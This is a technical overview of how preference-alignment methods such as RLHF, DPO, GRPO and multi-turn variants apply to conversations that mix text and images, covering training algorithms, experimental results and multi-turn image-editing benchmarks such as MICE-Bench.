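# Preference alignment for multi-turn conversations with interleaved text and images

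## Background: single-turn RLHF and interleaved conversations

Preference alignment means training a model on people's judgments about which of its outputs is better. The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Researchers developed this method for one prompt and one text answer, but people now have conversations in which they upload a photo, ask for a picture, and then ask for changes to the parts they dislike, while the assistant replies with a mix of text and images.

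A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. An interleaved conversation runs over several turns and mixes text and images on both sides. For example, a user asks for a picture of a blue ceramic vase on a wooden table, and for advice on which flowers would suit it. The model replies with an image of the vase in the middle of the table and a sentence recommending white tulips. In the second turn, the user asks the model to move the vase to the left end of the table and change nothing else. The model returns a new image and a line confirming the move. In the third turn, the user attaches a photo of a striped jug and writes only that the vase should look like this. A good third reply takes the stripes from the photo and keeps both the table and the vase's position at the left end, even though the third message mentions neither.

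### The single-turn pipeline

The form of RLHF used in most later work comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts, to get a starting policy. "Policy" is the usual word for the model in training, seen as a rule that picks a reply given what came before.

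The next step is to collect comparisons. In the simplest version, the starting policy generates two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues saved effort by having each labeler rank between four and nine answers, since a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so preference data is noisy even for single text answers.

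The training algorithm needs a score, and a comparison is not yet a score. A reward model supplies one. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and reply y. To connect scores with choices, researchers mostly assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

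$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With y_w for the reply the person chose and y_l for the other one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

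Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is σ(1), about 0.73. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and a stronger update narrows the gap.

Adding a hundred points to both scores would not change this calculation. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't determine how those replies compare with replies to other prompts. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This is harmless for isolated prompts, but in a conversation the prompt x grows with every turn, so the comparisons alone don't give scores from different turns a common baseline.

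Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups to test how well reward models predict people's choices. The models predicted correctly 72.4% of the time for labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the time for labelers in the held-out group. One labeler predicts another's choices about as well.

The last step trains the policy to earn high scores without wandering far from where it started:

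$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the frozen starting policy, and the KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. The penalty on a sampled reply is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref, so a reply that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty is needed because the reward model has only learned to score replies like those the starting policy produces. If the policy moves away from such replies, the scores become unreliable, and the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

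Ouyang and colleagues ran this step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training took place in a bandit environment, in which the policy replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends without a further response from the user. Only 8.4% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset were chat.

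### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each reply its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solve that for r, and the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from another's, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

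$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, giving most weight to pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO takes little compute because it requires no sampling during training. However, the policy learns only from a fixed set of replies, often generated by an earlier model, and not from its own latest mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

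Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling and drops a different component. PPO normally trains a value model alongside the policy, about as large as the policy itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO for mathematical problems, replaces that estimate with the average score of several replies to the same prompt. For a group of G replies with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of reply i is

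$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If GRPO samples four replies to a prompt and their rewards are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the 0.9 reply more likely and the 0.1 reply less likely. Every token in a reply, good or bad, receives that reply's advantage. Groups in GRPO tend to be large because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a reply's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other replies in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 replies per question.

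The same team tried a finer version for problems with several reasoning steps, in which a reward model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. They also found evidence for sampling from the current policy during training. On two benchmarks, fine-tuning a small model on correct answers from the current policy beat fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial one, and the difference appeared late in training, when the two policies had diverged. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on tool use in mathematics, keeps the basic formula unchanged but leaves out the KL penalty, and other researchers have since applied GRPO to images.

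### How one model produces text and images

All of these methods need the probability of a reply, which is easy to compute for text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens.

A unified multimodal model is a single model that both reads and produces text and images. Some generate images the same way they generate text. An encoder turns images into a sequence of codes, the model predicts the codes one after another, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts Chameleon and Emu 3 in this group. Xing, Jiang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Wan-Weaver* that images made this way still look worse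 than those from models that start from noise and refine it.

Flow matching belongs to that noise-refining family. In its simplest form, the network receives a mixture of a real image and pure noise and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the predicted directions. In practice, the steps usually run on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then restores the pixels.

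Hybrid models such as BAGEL and Transfusion write text token by token and make images by refining noise. Wang and colleagues' ILLUME-X, for example, puts text and image content in one sequence, with special markers at the beginning and end of each image. When the model emits the begin-image marker, it switches from predicting words to refining a block of noise into a picture, using everything earlier in the sequence. It can then return to text. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss for text and markers and the flow-matching loss for images. In the third turn of the vase conversation, such a model has the second picture of the vase in its context as an image, along with the photo of the jug.

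The alternative is a chat model that calls a separate image generator. The chat model sends the generator a text description, such as "striped ceramic vase, left end of a wooden table", sometimes with a reference picture. The generator has to take any detail the description omits, such as the grain of the wood, from the reference picture or invent it. This setup also has two sets of weights to train, and either model could cause a bad picture.

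The two designs can overlap. Wan-Weaver counts as a unified model, but it has a planner that writes text and detailed image descriptions and a visualizer that generates images from those descriptions. Each has its own weights, and they are trained largely separately. Xing and colleagues found that written descriptions alone lose subtle context, so the visualizer also uses the planner's internal features from around where the description occurs. Each finished image goes back into the history for the planner to use.

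### Which systems hold such conversations

Google's Gemini can produce text and images in the same reply. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* says Nano Banana is the name for Gemini's native image generation, which works conversationally from text, images or video. According to Firebase's developer documentation, *Generate & edit images using Gemini Nano Banana*, one reply can contain a whole blog post with its pictures, which used to require combining several models. Developers choose whether replies contain only images or both images and text. The newest version, from December 2026, is Nano Banana 3, which Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, advertise as capable of "durable multi-turn edits".

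ChatGPT is the other large case. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, reports usage of 4 billion images a week across the company's products. Two months earlier, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported 3 billion and promised that in long conversations earlier changes would more often survive later ones, without a gradual loss of image quality. OpenAI illustrated this with videos but gave no scores. Users of version 2.5 can also draw a sketch or pin comments to a spot on an image, so feedback need not be verbal. OpenAI sells the image models separately to developers, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* treats them as distinct models when discussing their training data, but the launch announcement doesn't explain how they connect to the language model in ChatGPT.

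BAGEL is the usual starting point among open models, and other researchers have fine-tuned it to reason in mixed text and images. Wang et al. and Xing et al. both observe that most unified models accept mixed input but typically return either text or an image, often with the choice fixed in advance. ILLUME-X and Wan-Weaver, both from 2026, are attempts to remove this limit. In Xing et al.'s tests, Wan-Weaver beat the leading open models and matched the commercial Nano Banana. Both projects focus on long mixed answers to a single request, which is a different skill from taking corrections over several turns.

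### Earlier preference data for images

Researchers had collected preferences about images for years before the work on interleaved conversations, but mostly in one direction at a time, such as from text to image. In text-to-image work, people judged images generated from a written prompt. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists HPS, a classifier that rates generated images, and ImageReward, which learned from experts' preferences and was then used to fine-tune an image generator. RAHF added heatmaps to the scores, as well as the prompt keywords that the image had missed.

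Work in the other direction, with images as input and text as output, focused mainly on stopping models from describing things that were not in the picture. Fact-RLHF and RLHF-V both addressed this problem, and MM-RLHF covered a wider range of questions. The single-turn method carried over with little change. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 200,000 preference pairs from RLHF-V, MM-RLHF, VL-Feedback and similar datasets, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as above with an image added to the prompt. They were surprised to find that text-only preference pairs also improved a reward model's judgments about images. Align-Anything (2024) extended preference data to audio and video.

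Nearly all of the human preference comparisons used in RLHF are between two candidate replies to a single prompt. InterMT, released in May 2025, was the first dataset of human preferences over multi-turn conversations that interleave text and images.

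## Which assumptions of single-turn RLHF fail in a conversation

The RLHF objective doesn't limit the length of the prompt, so a developer can put the whole conversation so far into x, ask people to compare two replies to the latest message, and train exactly as before. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes this as the standard way to fit multi-turn data into single-turn methods, and Rafailov et al. used it for DPO.

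A longer prompt lets the model read the earlier turns, but it changes neither where those turns came from nor what happens after the reply. The single-turn recipe rests on five assumptions that are true, or at least harmless, for isolated prompts:

- The history comes from logged data. In use, the model continues conversations that contain its own earlier replies, mistakes included.
- The label covers only the present reply. In a conversation, a reply also affects what the user writes next and how well the later turns can go.
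- The user's wishes stay fixed, and the prompt states them. People often reveal their wishes bit by bit, and they may change their minds when they see a result.
- The reply has one modality. An assistant that can both write and draw has to choose between them at every turn.
- The context is short. Every turn adds text, and every image adds many more tokens.

### The conversation as a Markov decision process

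A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of choices that have later consequences. For a conversation, the state is everything up to and including the user's latest message, s_t = (u₁, y₁, u₂, …, u_t), where u stands for a user message and y for a reply. The action is the model's whole reply y_t. The user then writes the next message, which the model can influence but not control:

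$$u_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, y_t)$$

Training tries to maximise the expected total reward over the H turns of the conversation,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at turn t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. The reward can also be zero until the end, when someone judges the whole conversation.

The most useful quantity here is the Q-value, Q^π(s, y), which is the total reward expected from now on if the model gives reply y in state s and then follows policy π for the rest of the conversation. When H = 1, there is no next message, so the Q-value equals the immediate reward and the problem reduces to the single-turn case.

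The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as interactive if the model's reply affects what comes next, and static if it doesn't. By this definition, a benchmark with a fixed transcript is static, however many turns it has, and so is preference training on logged histories.

### Training on the model's own earlier replies

A model trained on logged conversations learns to continue histories that contain another policy's responses. When it talks with users, the histories contain its own responses instead, so they differ from those in the training data. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift and designed REFUEL to remove it.

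REFUEL lets the current policy hold a conversation with a simulated user, stops at a random turn, and samples two different replies there. The policy then finishes both conversations, and a reward model scores each from beginning to end. Since the two conversations share everything before that turn, the difference between their scores, R − R′, is on average the difference between the Q-values of the two replies. The update fits the policy to this difference by minimising

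$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[R - R'\big]\right)^2$$

where π_t is the policy before the update and η controls how far one update can move it. A reply that led to a better conversation becomes more likely relative to the alternative.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B acting as the user. They also trained versions with logged histories and versions that optimised only the last reply, all with the same type of update. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the starting model's, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

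| Source of the history | What training optimises | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | Last reply only | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| The model itself | Last reply only | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Logged data | Rest of the conversation | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The model itself | Rest of the conversation (REFUEL) | 54.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

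Each change alone adds a little under three points to the average, and the two together add almost five. With 500 test conversations, a single win rate has a standard error of about two points, so small gaps between cells mean little. The trend over turns is more informative. The version closest to single-turn RLHF starts best but loses its whole advantage by turn five, while REFUEL improves over the conversation and beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama at turns four and five.

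A later experiment, in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), isolates the effect of the history more sharply. It uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a complete maths problem in one prompt, while the student gets the same facts over several turns. Training moves the student's token probabilities for the final answer towards the teacher's. Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.0% accuracy when the student's earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and 71.7% when the student had just written them itself. The second result is about the same as the untrained model's 71.5% on the complete problem.

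Only the final answer produced a training signal in this stage, so the objection at the start of this section is partly right. Training on the last turn can achieve a lot, provided that the model wrote the history. However, Chen and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model to wait or ask for details while facts were missing, which still required someone to decide what a good early reply looks like.

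### When a label on one reply is enough

Suppose a user asks for a poster for a school concert. Reply A is a handsome finished poster with an invented date and venue. Reply B is a rough layout with a question about the date, venue and performers. A labeler scores each turn from 0 to 3. The conversation that begins with A gets 3, 1 and 1, because the later turns are needed to correct wrong guesses. The conversation that begins with B gets 2, 3 and 3.

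If these scores are treated as Bradley–Terry rewards, A's one-point lead at turn one means that a person prefers A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Over the whole conversation, A totals 5 and B totals 8, so a person prefers B with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95. The model therefore becomes more likely to guess if it is trained on the turn-one label, and more likely to ask if it is trained on the conversation-level label.

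Labels at turns two and three don't correct this, because the 1 after reply A and the 3 after reply B belong to different histories and no labeler compares them. Which reply has the higher total also depends on how much later turns count. With a discount factor γ, the totals are 3 + γ + γ² for A and 2 + 3γ + 3γ² for B, so B's is higher only if γ is above about 0.37. Single-turn training amounts to setting γ to zero.

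A turn-level label would lead to the right choice if it reflected the Q-value, which here means labeling the two opening replies with the 5 and the 8. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this. If, in every state, the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q^π as the old policy's, then the new policy does at least as well over the whole conversation. The proof switches policies one turn at a time. Using the new policy for the first turn and the old one afterwards can't lower the expected total, by assumption. Neither can extending the new policy to the second turn, and so on to the end.

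Ordinary single-turn GRPO can improve a whole conversation, as long as its reward model predicts long-run value. The IterPO method deploys the current policy, records complete conversations, and labels each reply with the discounted reward that followed it. It then fits a reward model to those labels, runs GRPO against that model, and deploys the updated policy to collect new conversations.

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks between two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward only at the end. Their myopic baseline ran GRPO on each turn as a separate problem. In Deal or No Deal, where two parties divide a set of objects, IterPO earned an average discounted reward of 0.70 and the baseline earned 0.58. In a job negotiation with five issues, the scores were 0.35 and 0.28. The two were nearly equal when haggling over a single price, at 0.55 and 0.54,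 and IterPO was slightly behind in one task about dividing camping supplies. Looking ahead seems to help most when there are several issues to trade against one another, although six simulated tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

The condition is harder to meet with human labels than with recorded outcomes. A clarifying question can be worth a lot, but only if the user answers it and the model uses the answer well, and the labeler must judge the question before seeing either. Its value also depends on the model's current policy, so a label that is correct when collected can become wrong after training changes the model. IterPO keeps collecting new conversations for this reason.

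### Learning from preferences between whole conversations

The alternative is to have people, or a model standing in for them, compare finished conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) shows how to train on such comparisons. In its setting, two conversations start from the same context and run for H turns, and the only feedback is which one is better. One of its examples is a car dealer whose very high opening price looks like a bad move in isolation but may be part of a good strategy.

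They don't assume that a hidden score explains the preferences, as Bradley–Terry does. Instead they look for a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a conversation held by π wins against one held by π′. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two players who each choose a policy. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty of strength α keeps the policy near a reference policy μ.

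The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), needs a preference model, which the researchers train beforehand on pairs of conversations. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The current policy holds two complete conversations from each of a batch of starting contexts.
2. The preference model reads both and returns the probability that one is better than the other.
3. A value model learns to predict, from the state at each turn, how this final comparison will turn out, minus the KL penalties still to come.
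4. The policy update raises the probability of replies that did better than the value model predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse.

The policy therefore improves by competing with itself. In its exact form, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q(s,y)}$$

where t now counts rounds of training and η is the learning rate. The Q-value here is the chance of winning the final comparison after reply y, less the penalties. The opposing conversation starts at the first turn, not at state s. A reply thus has to hold up against conversations that took another path from the beginning, which is the comparison between A's 1 and B's 3 that turn-level labels leave out.

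Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium. After t rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium policy and the current one is at most

$$\frac{32\,H\,\bar{Q}^2}{\alpha^2\,(t+1)}$$

where Q̄ is a bound on the size of the Q-values. Twice as many rounds roughly halve the bound. But their bound on Q̄ can itself grow in proportion to H, and then the guarantee worsens with the cube of the number of turns. The proof covers the case with exact Q-values and a separately adjustable probability for every reply in every state. The neural network version estimates the Q-values and leaves out the term that keeps successive policies close together.

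The main experiment used a text-only game called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that has its own way of learning. Google's Gemini Ultra generated the example conversations and supplied the preferences. The team trained small T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and compared MTPO with two single-turn methods. The first used a model to judge two candidate replies by their likely effect on the conversation. The second continued the conversation from both replies and compared the endings.

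With Gemini Ultra as the judge, multi-turn RLHF, which learns a Bradley–Terry reward from whole conversations, beat single-turn RLHF in 55% of comparisons at the smaller size and 82% at the larger. A variant of MTPO that mixes some of the reference policy into its self-play beat single-turn RLHF in 72% of comparisons at the smaller size and 95% at the larger. It also beat multi-turn RLHF, in 71% and 86% respectively.

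In a separate evaluation with a smaller judge, MTPO won 60% of comparisons against single-turn RLHF, even though the RLHF labels came from comparing how the conversations ended and so took later turns into account. Lang and colleagues suspect that the estimates went out of date as the policy changed, a problem that IterPO handles with new data.

In a second game, a dealer model tried to sell a car at a high price. MTPO learned from preferences alone and reached an average price score of 58.6, against 58.4 for reinforcement learning trained directly on the price and 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF. These results support conversation-level labels, but the models were tiny by current standards. Gemini Ultra both provided the training preferences and judged the results, so no human preferences were involved.

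### What newer evidence from text shows

The clearest evidence that single-turn quality doesn't carry over to conversations comes from tests of 15 finished models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025). Laban and Hayashi split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instruction in one prompt. They kept 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

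Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Models' best runs were about 16% worse than in the single-turn setting, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. In one variant, where the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a final message, GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the reminder and 90.9 when the same list was the entire conversation. Since the final message contained all the information needed, the earlier turns probably caused the remaining 14-point loss.

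The problem is smaller in newer models but persists. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the test with newer models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, while the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. The researchers then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 51% of the failures into successes but 15% of the successes into failures. It helped with calls to software tools and hurt with code, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. A blanket rule to ignore a model's earlier replies would therefore discard some useful work.

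Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, that 17 models did worse on clinical questions when the answer options arrived over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that performance still drops in multi-turn conversations when models have access to retrieved documents, though at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

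Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversations. Laban and Hayashi emphasise the models' unreliability, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it. Chen and colleagues' results support the view that models already have the ability and training can bring it out. Their method brought five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance on maths. These findings do not prove that single-turn RLHF caused the problem, but rewarding the immediate reply gives a model little reason to ask questions before answering.

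Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) changed that reward directly in *CollabLLM*. For each candidate reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. This reward is again a Q-value, estimated by simulation. The score combines task success with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

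Training Llama-3.1-8B with online DPO on these rewards raised its accuracy on hard maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%, while just prompting the model to ask questions gave 12.5%. On document editing, the interactivity rating doubled from 46 to 92, but the training had partly rewarded the same quantity. A study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant is better evidence. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut their time by 10.4%.

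These experiments provide less evidence about users who change their minds, because the simulated users mostly had a fixed goal from the beginning and only revealed it slowly. As an exception, Chen and colleagues tested a user who stated wrong numbers and corrected them later, and their trained model's accuracy barely changed. But a user who corrects a fact is a simpler case than one who sees a finished poster and realises that they wanted something else.

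### What images add

When replies can include images, the model must also choose whether to write, draw, do both, or ask a question first, and the best choice depends on the turns that follow. An early sketch may reveal a preference the user couldn't have put into words, but it may also commit the conversation to a layout nobody asked for. To learn this choice from preferences, the reward has to score text, images and questions on one scale. A dataset that compares only images with images can't provide that scale. *InterMT* (2025) covers mixed text and images with both turn-level preferences, which compare candidate replies to the same history, and conversation-level preferences, which compare whole conversations that start from the same question.

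Later turns can depend on pictures the model has already shown. In the vase conversation, the request to move the vase and change nothing else is meaningless without the earlier image. In the text experiments, researchers could replace every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" because the user's messages contained the whole task. Here, part of the task is in the model's own output. If the second picture accidentally alters the grain of the table, a faithful third picture will preserve the altered grain, and a turn-level label may reward it for doing so. This carrying forward of errors, called state contamination, occurs alongside context dilution, in which early instructions lose influence as image tokens accumulate.

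## Measuring where a model fails over a conversation

A model can produce a wrong picture at turn three because it has lost track of an instruction from turn one, or because it correctly followed the picture from turn two, which was already wrong. The two failures look alike to the user but call for different training, so a test run before and after training has to distinguish between them as well as count bad pictures.

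### Context dilution and state contamination

In context dilution, early instructions lose influence as the context grows. Suppose the vase conversation opens with the rule that everything added to the picture must be blue. By the third turn, this one-sentence rule shares the context with several pictures, each taking up far more tokens than the rule.

In *Edit-R2*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect inside BAGEL by recording its attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the model's current computation. As a session went on, BAGEL's image generator gave much less attention to the prompts from earlier turns. The team also trained a version of BAGEL for multi-turn editing. In one session about a bench, this version attended to the word "bench" five times as strongly as the original at turn two and ten times as strongly at turn three. The original's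 attention was scattered over the wrong parts of the picture, and its edits went wrong. Ye and colleagues blame the drop in attention on the large number of image tokens and on BAGEL's position encoding, which weakens attention between distant tokens.

The evidence is only suggestive, because low attention to an instruction doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect, and the fivefold and tenfold figures come from a single session. The trained version also rewrites each request in full before it draws, so the difference may only reflect that the word "bench" was nearer.

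State contamination, the carrying forward of earlier errors, is easier to isolate. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) told image-editing models to leave a picture unchanged, then repeated the instruction on each output. Small errors accumulated with every turn. Context dilution can't explain this, because there was no early instruction to forget. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the models training on clean source images but working from their own imperfect outputs in use. This is the covariate shift that REFUEL addresses in text.

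Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *MTEdit*, using 5,000 sessions of eight edits each. When each output became the next input, image quality on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.32 to 3.70 with Google's Nano Banana 2, and from 4.28 to 3.83 with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. They also had a model draw four successive states side by side on one canvas, so it received its own output as input only once in eight turns. Quality then stayed between 4.27 and 4.30. The team discarded failed canvases, which favors the second method, but the steady decline in the first is hard to explain without contamination from earlier outputs.

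### Why many multi-turn tests need no memory

A session can have many turns and still require no memory of earlier ones. If the messages are "remove the lamp", "make the cup red" and "add a bench to the left of the hydrant", a model can carry out each one using only that message and the latest picture. Ye and colleagues call such tests history-agnostic.

Doing well on EdiVal-Bench doesn't depend on access to the conversation history. *EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which is built from 572 real photos with three edits each. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 ranked first, though it saw only the current prompt and the image it was editing. GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2, which can use the conversation so far, scored slightly lower.

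Zhao and colleagues' LME-Bench has the same property by design. It contains 100 sessions of ten edits, and each edit starts only from the previous output. These tests are still useful because they measure contamination without much interference from dilution.

A test of memory must require information that the latest picture doesn't contain. If the user said earlier that everything added must be blue, "add a cup" tests memory, because a picture of a vase and a table doesn't show that rule. "Make it bigger" also tests memory, because the picture doesn't show which object the user mentioned last.

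### MICE-Bench

Ye and colleagues built MICE-Bench to test these two cases. It has 720 three-turn editing sessions, half for memory and half for resolving references.

An automatic pipeline, adapted from EdiVal-Agent, writes the sessions. A vision-language model lists the objects in a photo, and GroundingDINO, a detector that searches for objects by name, removes any it can't find. A language model then writes three instructions from nine types of edit, such as adding, removing or moving an object, or changing its color, material or number of copies. The pipeline updates the object list after each instruction, so the third instruction never involves an object that the second removed.

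In a memory session, the first message sets a rule for everything that follows, for example that all added or changed elements must be red. The pipeline excludes requests that would let a model follow the rule by accident. If the color is brown, the language model is not allowed to propose adding a log, since logs are brown anyway. The pipeline also excludes later requests to recolor an object, because they would contradict the rule.

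In a reference session, two or three turns concern the same object, and the later messages use pronouns. In one session, the user asks the model to change a red cup to blue, then to "move it to the table", then to "remove it". Other sessions use "its" for a property of the object, or "there" for the place where a removed object was.

Some turns in the memory sessions don't test memory, because the rule is in the current message at turn one and removals are exempt from the rule. They make up 140 of the 1,080 instructions in these sessions.

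Three metrics cover each turn:

- Instruction following (IF) is 1 if the latest edit succeeded and 0 if it didn't. GroundingDINO checks additions, removals, positions and counts, for instance by counting five dogs when the user asked for five. A vision-language model checks changes such as color and background.
- Content consistency (CC) compares the current picture with the original photo, outside the parts that the user asked to change.
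- Global awareness (GA) is 1 if the edit follows both the latest message and the session's rule, or applies to the object that the pronoun refers to. The judge is a vision-language model that sees the entire session. Tinting the whole picture red doesn't count as adding a red object.

For content consistency, another network turns image regions into feature vectors and measures their similarity. With s_bg for the similarity of the background, U for the set of objects that no instruction has touched, and s_o for the similarity of object o,

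$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(s_{\mathrm{bg}} + \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{o \in U} s_o\right)$$

The table gives Ye and colleagues' results in percent, for turns one, two and three, leaving out the model they trained themselves.

| Model | Instruction following | Content consistency | Global awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 66.3 / 60.4 / 62.1 | 75.2 / 68.1 / 60.6 | 61.3 / 59.9 / 52.8 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 62.7 / 49.5 / 58.0 | 87.4 / 82.6 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 46.3 / 52.4 |
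| BAGEL | 51.4 / 42.1 / 50.2 | 89.1 / 85.3 / 79.9 | 44.7 / 39.6 / 43.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 58.6 / 46.5 / 25.0 | 81.2 / 77.6 / 72.5 | 52.8 / 46.5 / 20.8 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 43.2 / 32.6 / 33.9 | 73.3 / 71.5 / 68.5 | 38.3 / 32.6 / 31.9 |
| OmniGen | 44.4 / 37.5 / 41.0 | 56.8 / 50.4 / 47.4 | 38.1 / 32.7 / 36.8 |
| VINCIE | 34.8 / 34.7 / 43.8 | 71.5 / 63.4 / 58.0 | 31.7 / 31.9 / 26.9 |

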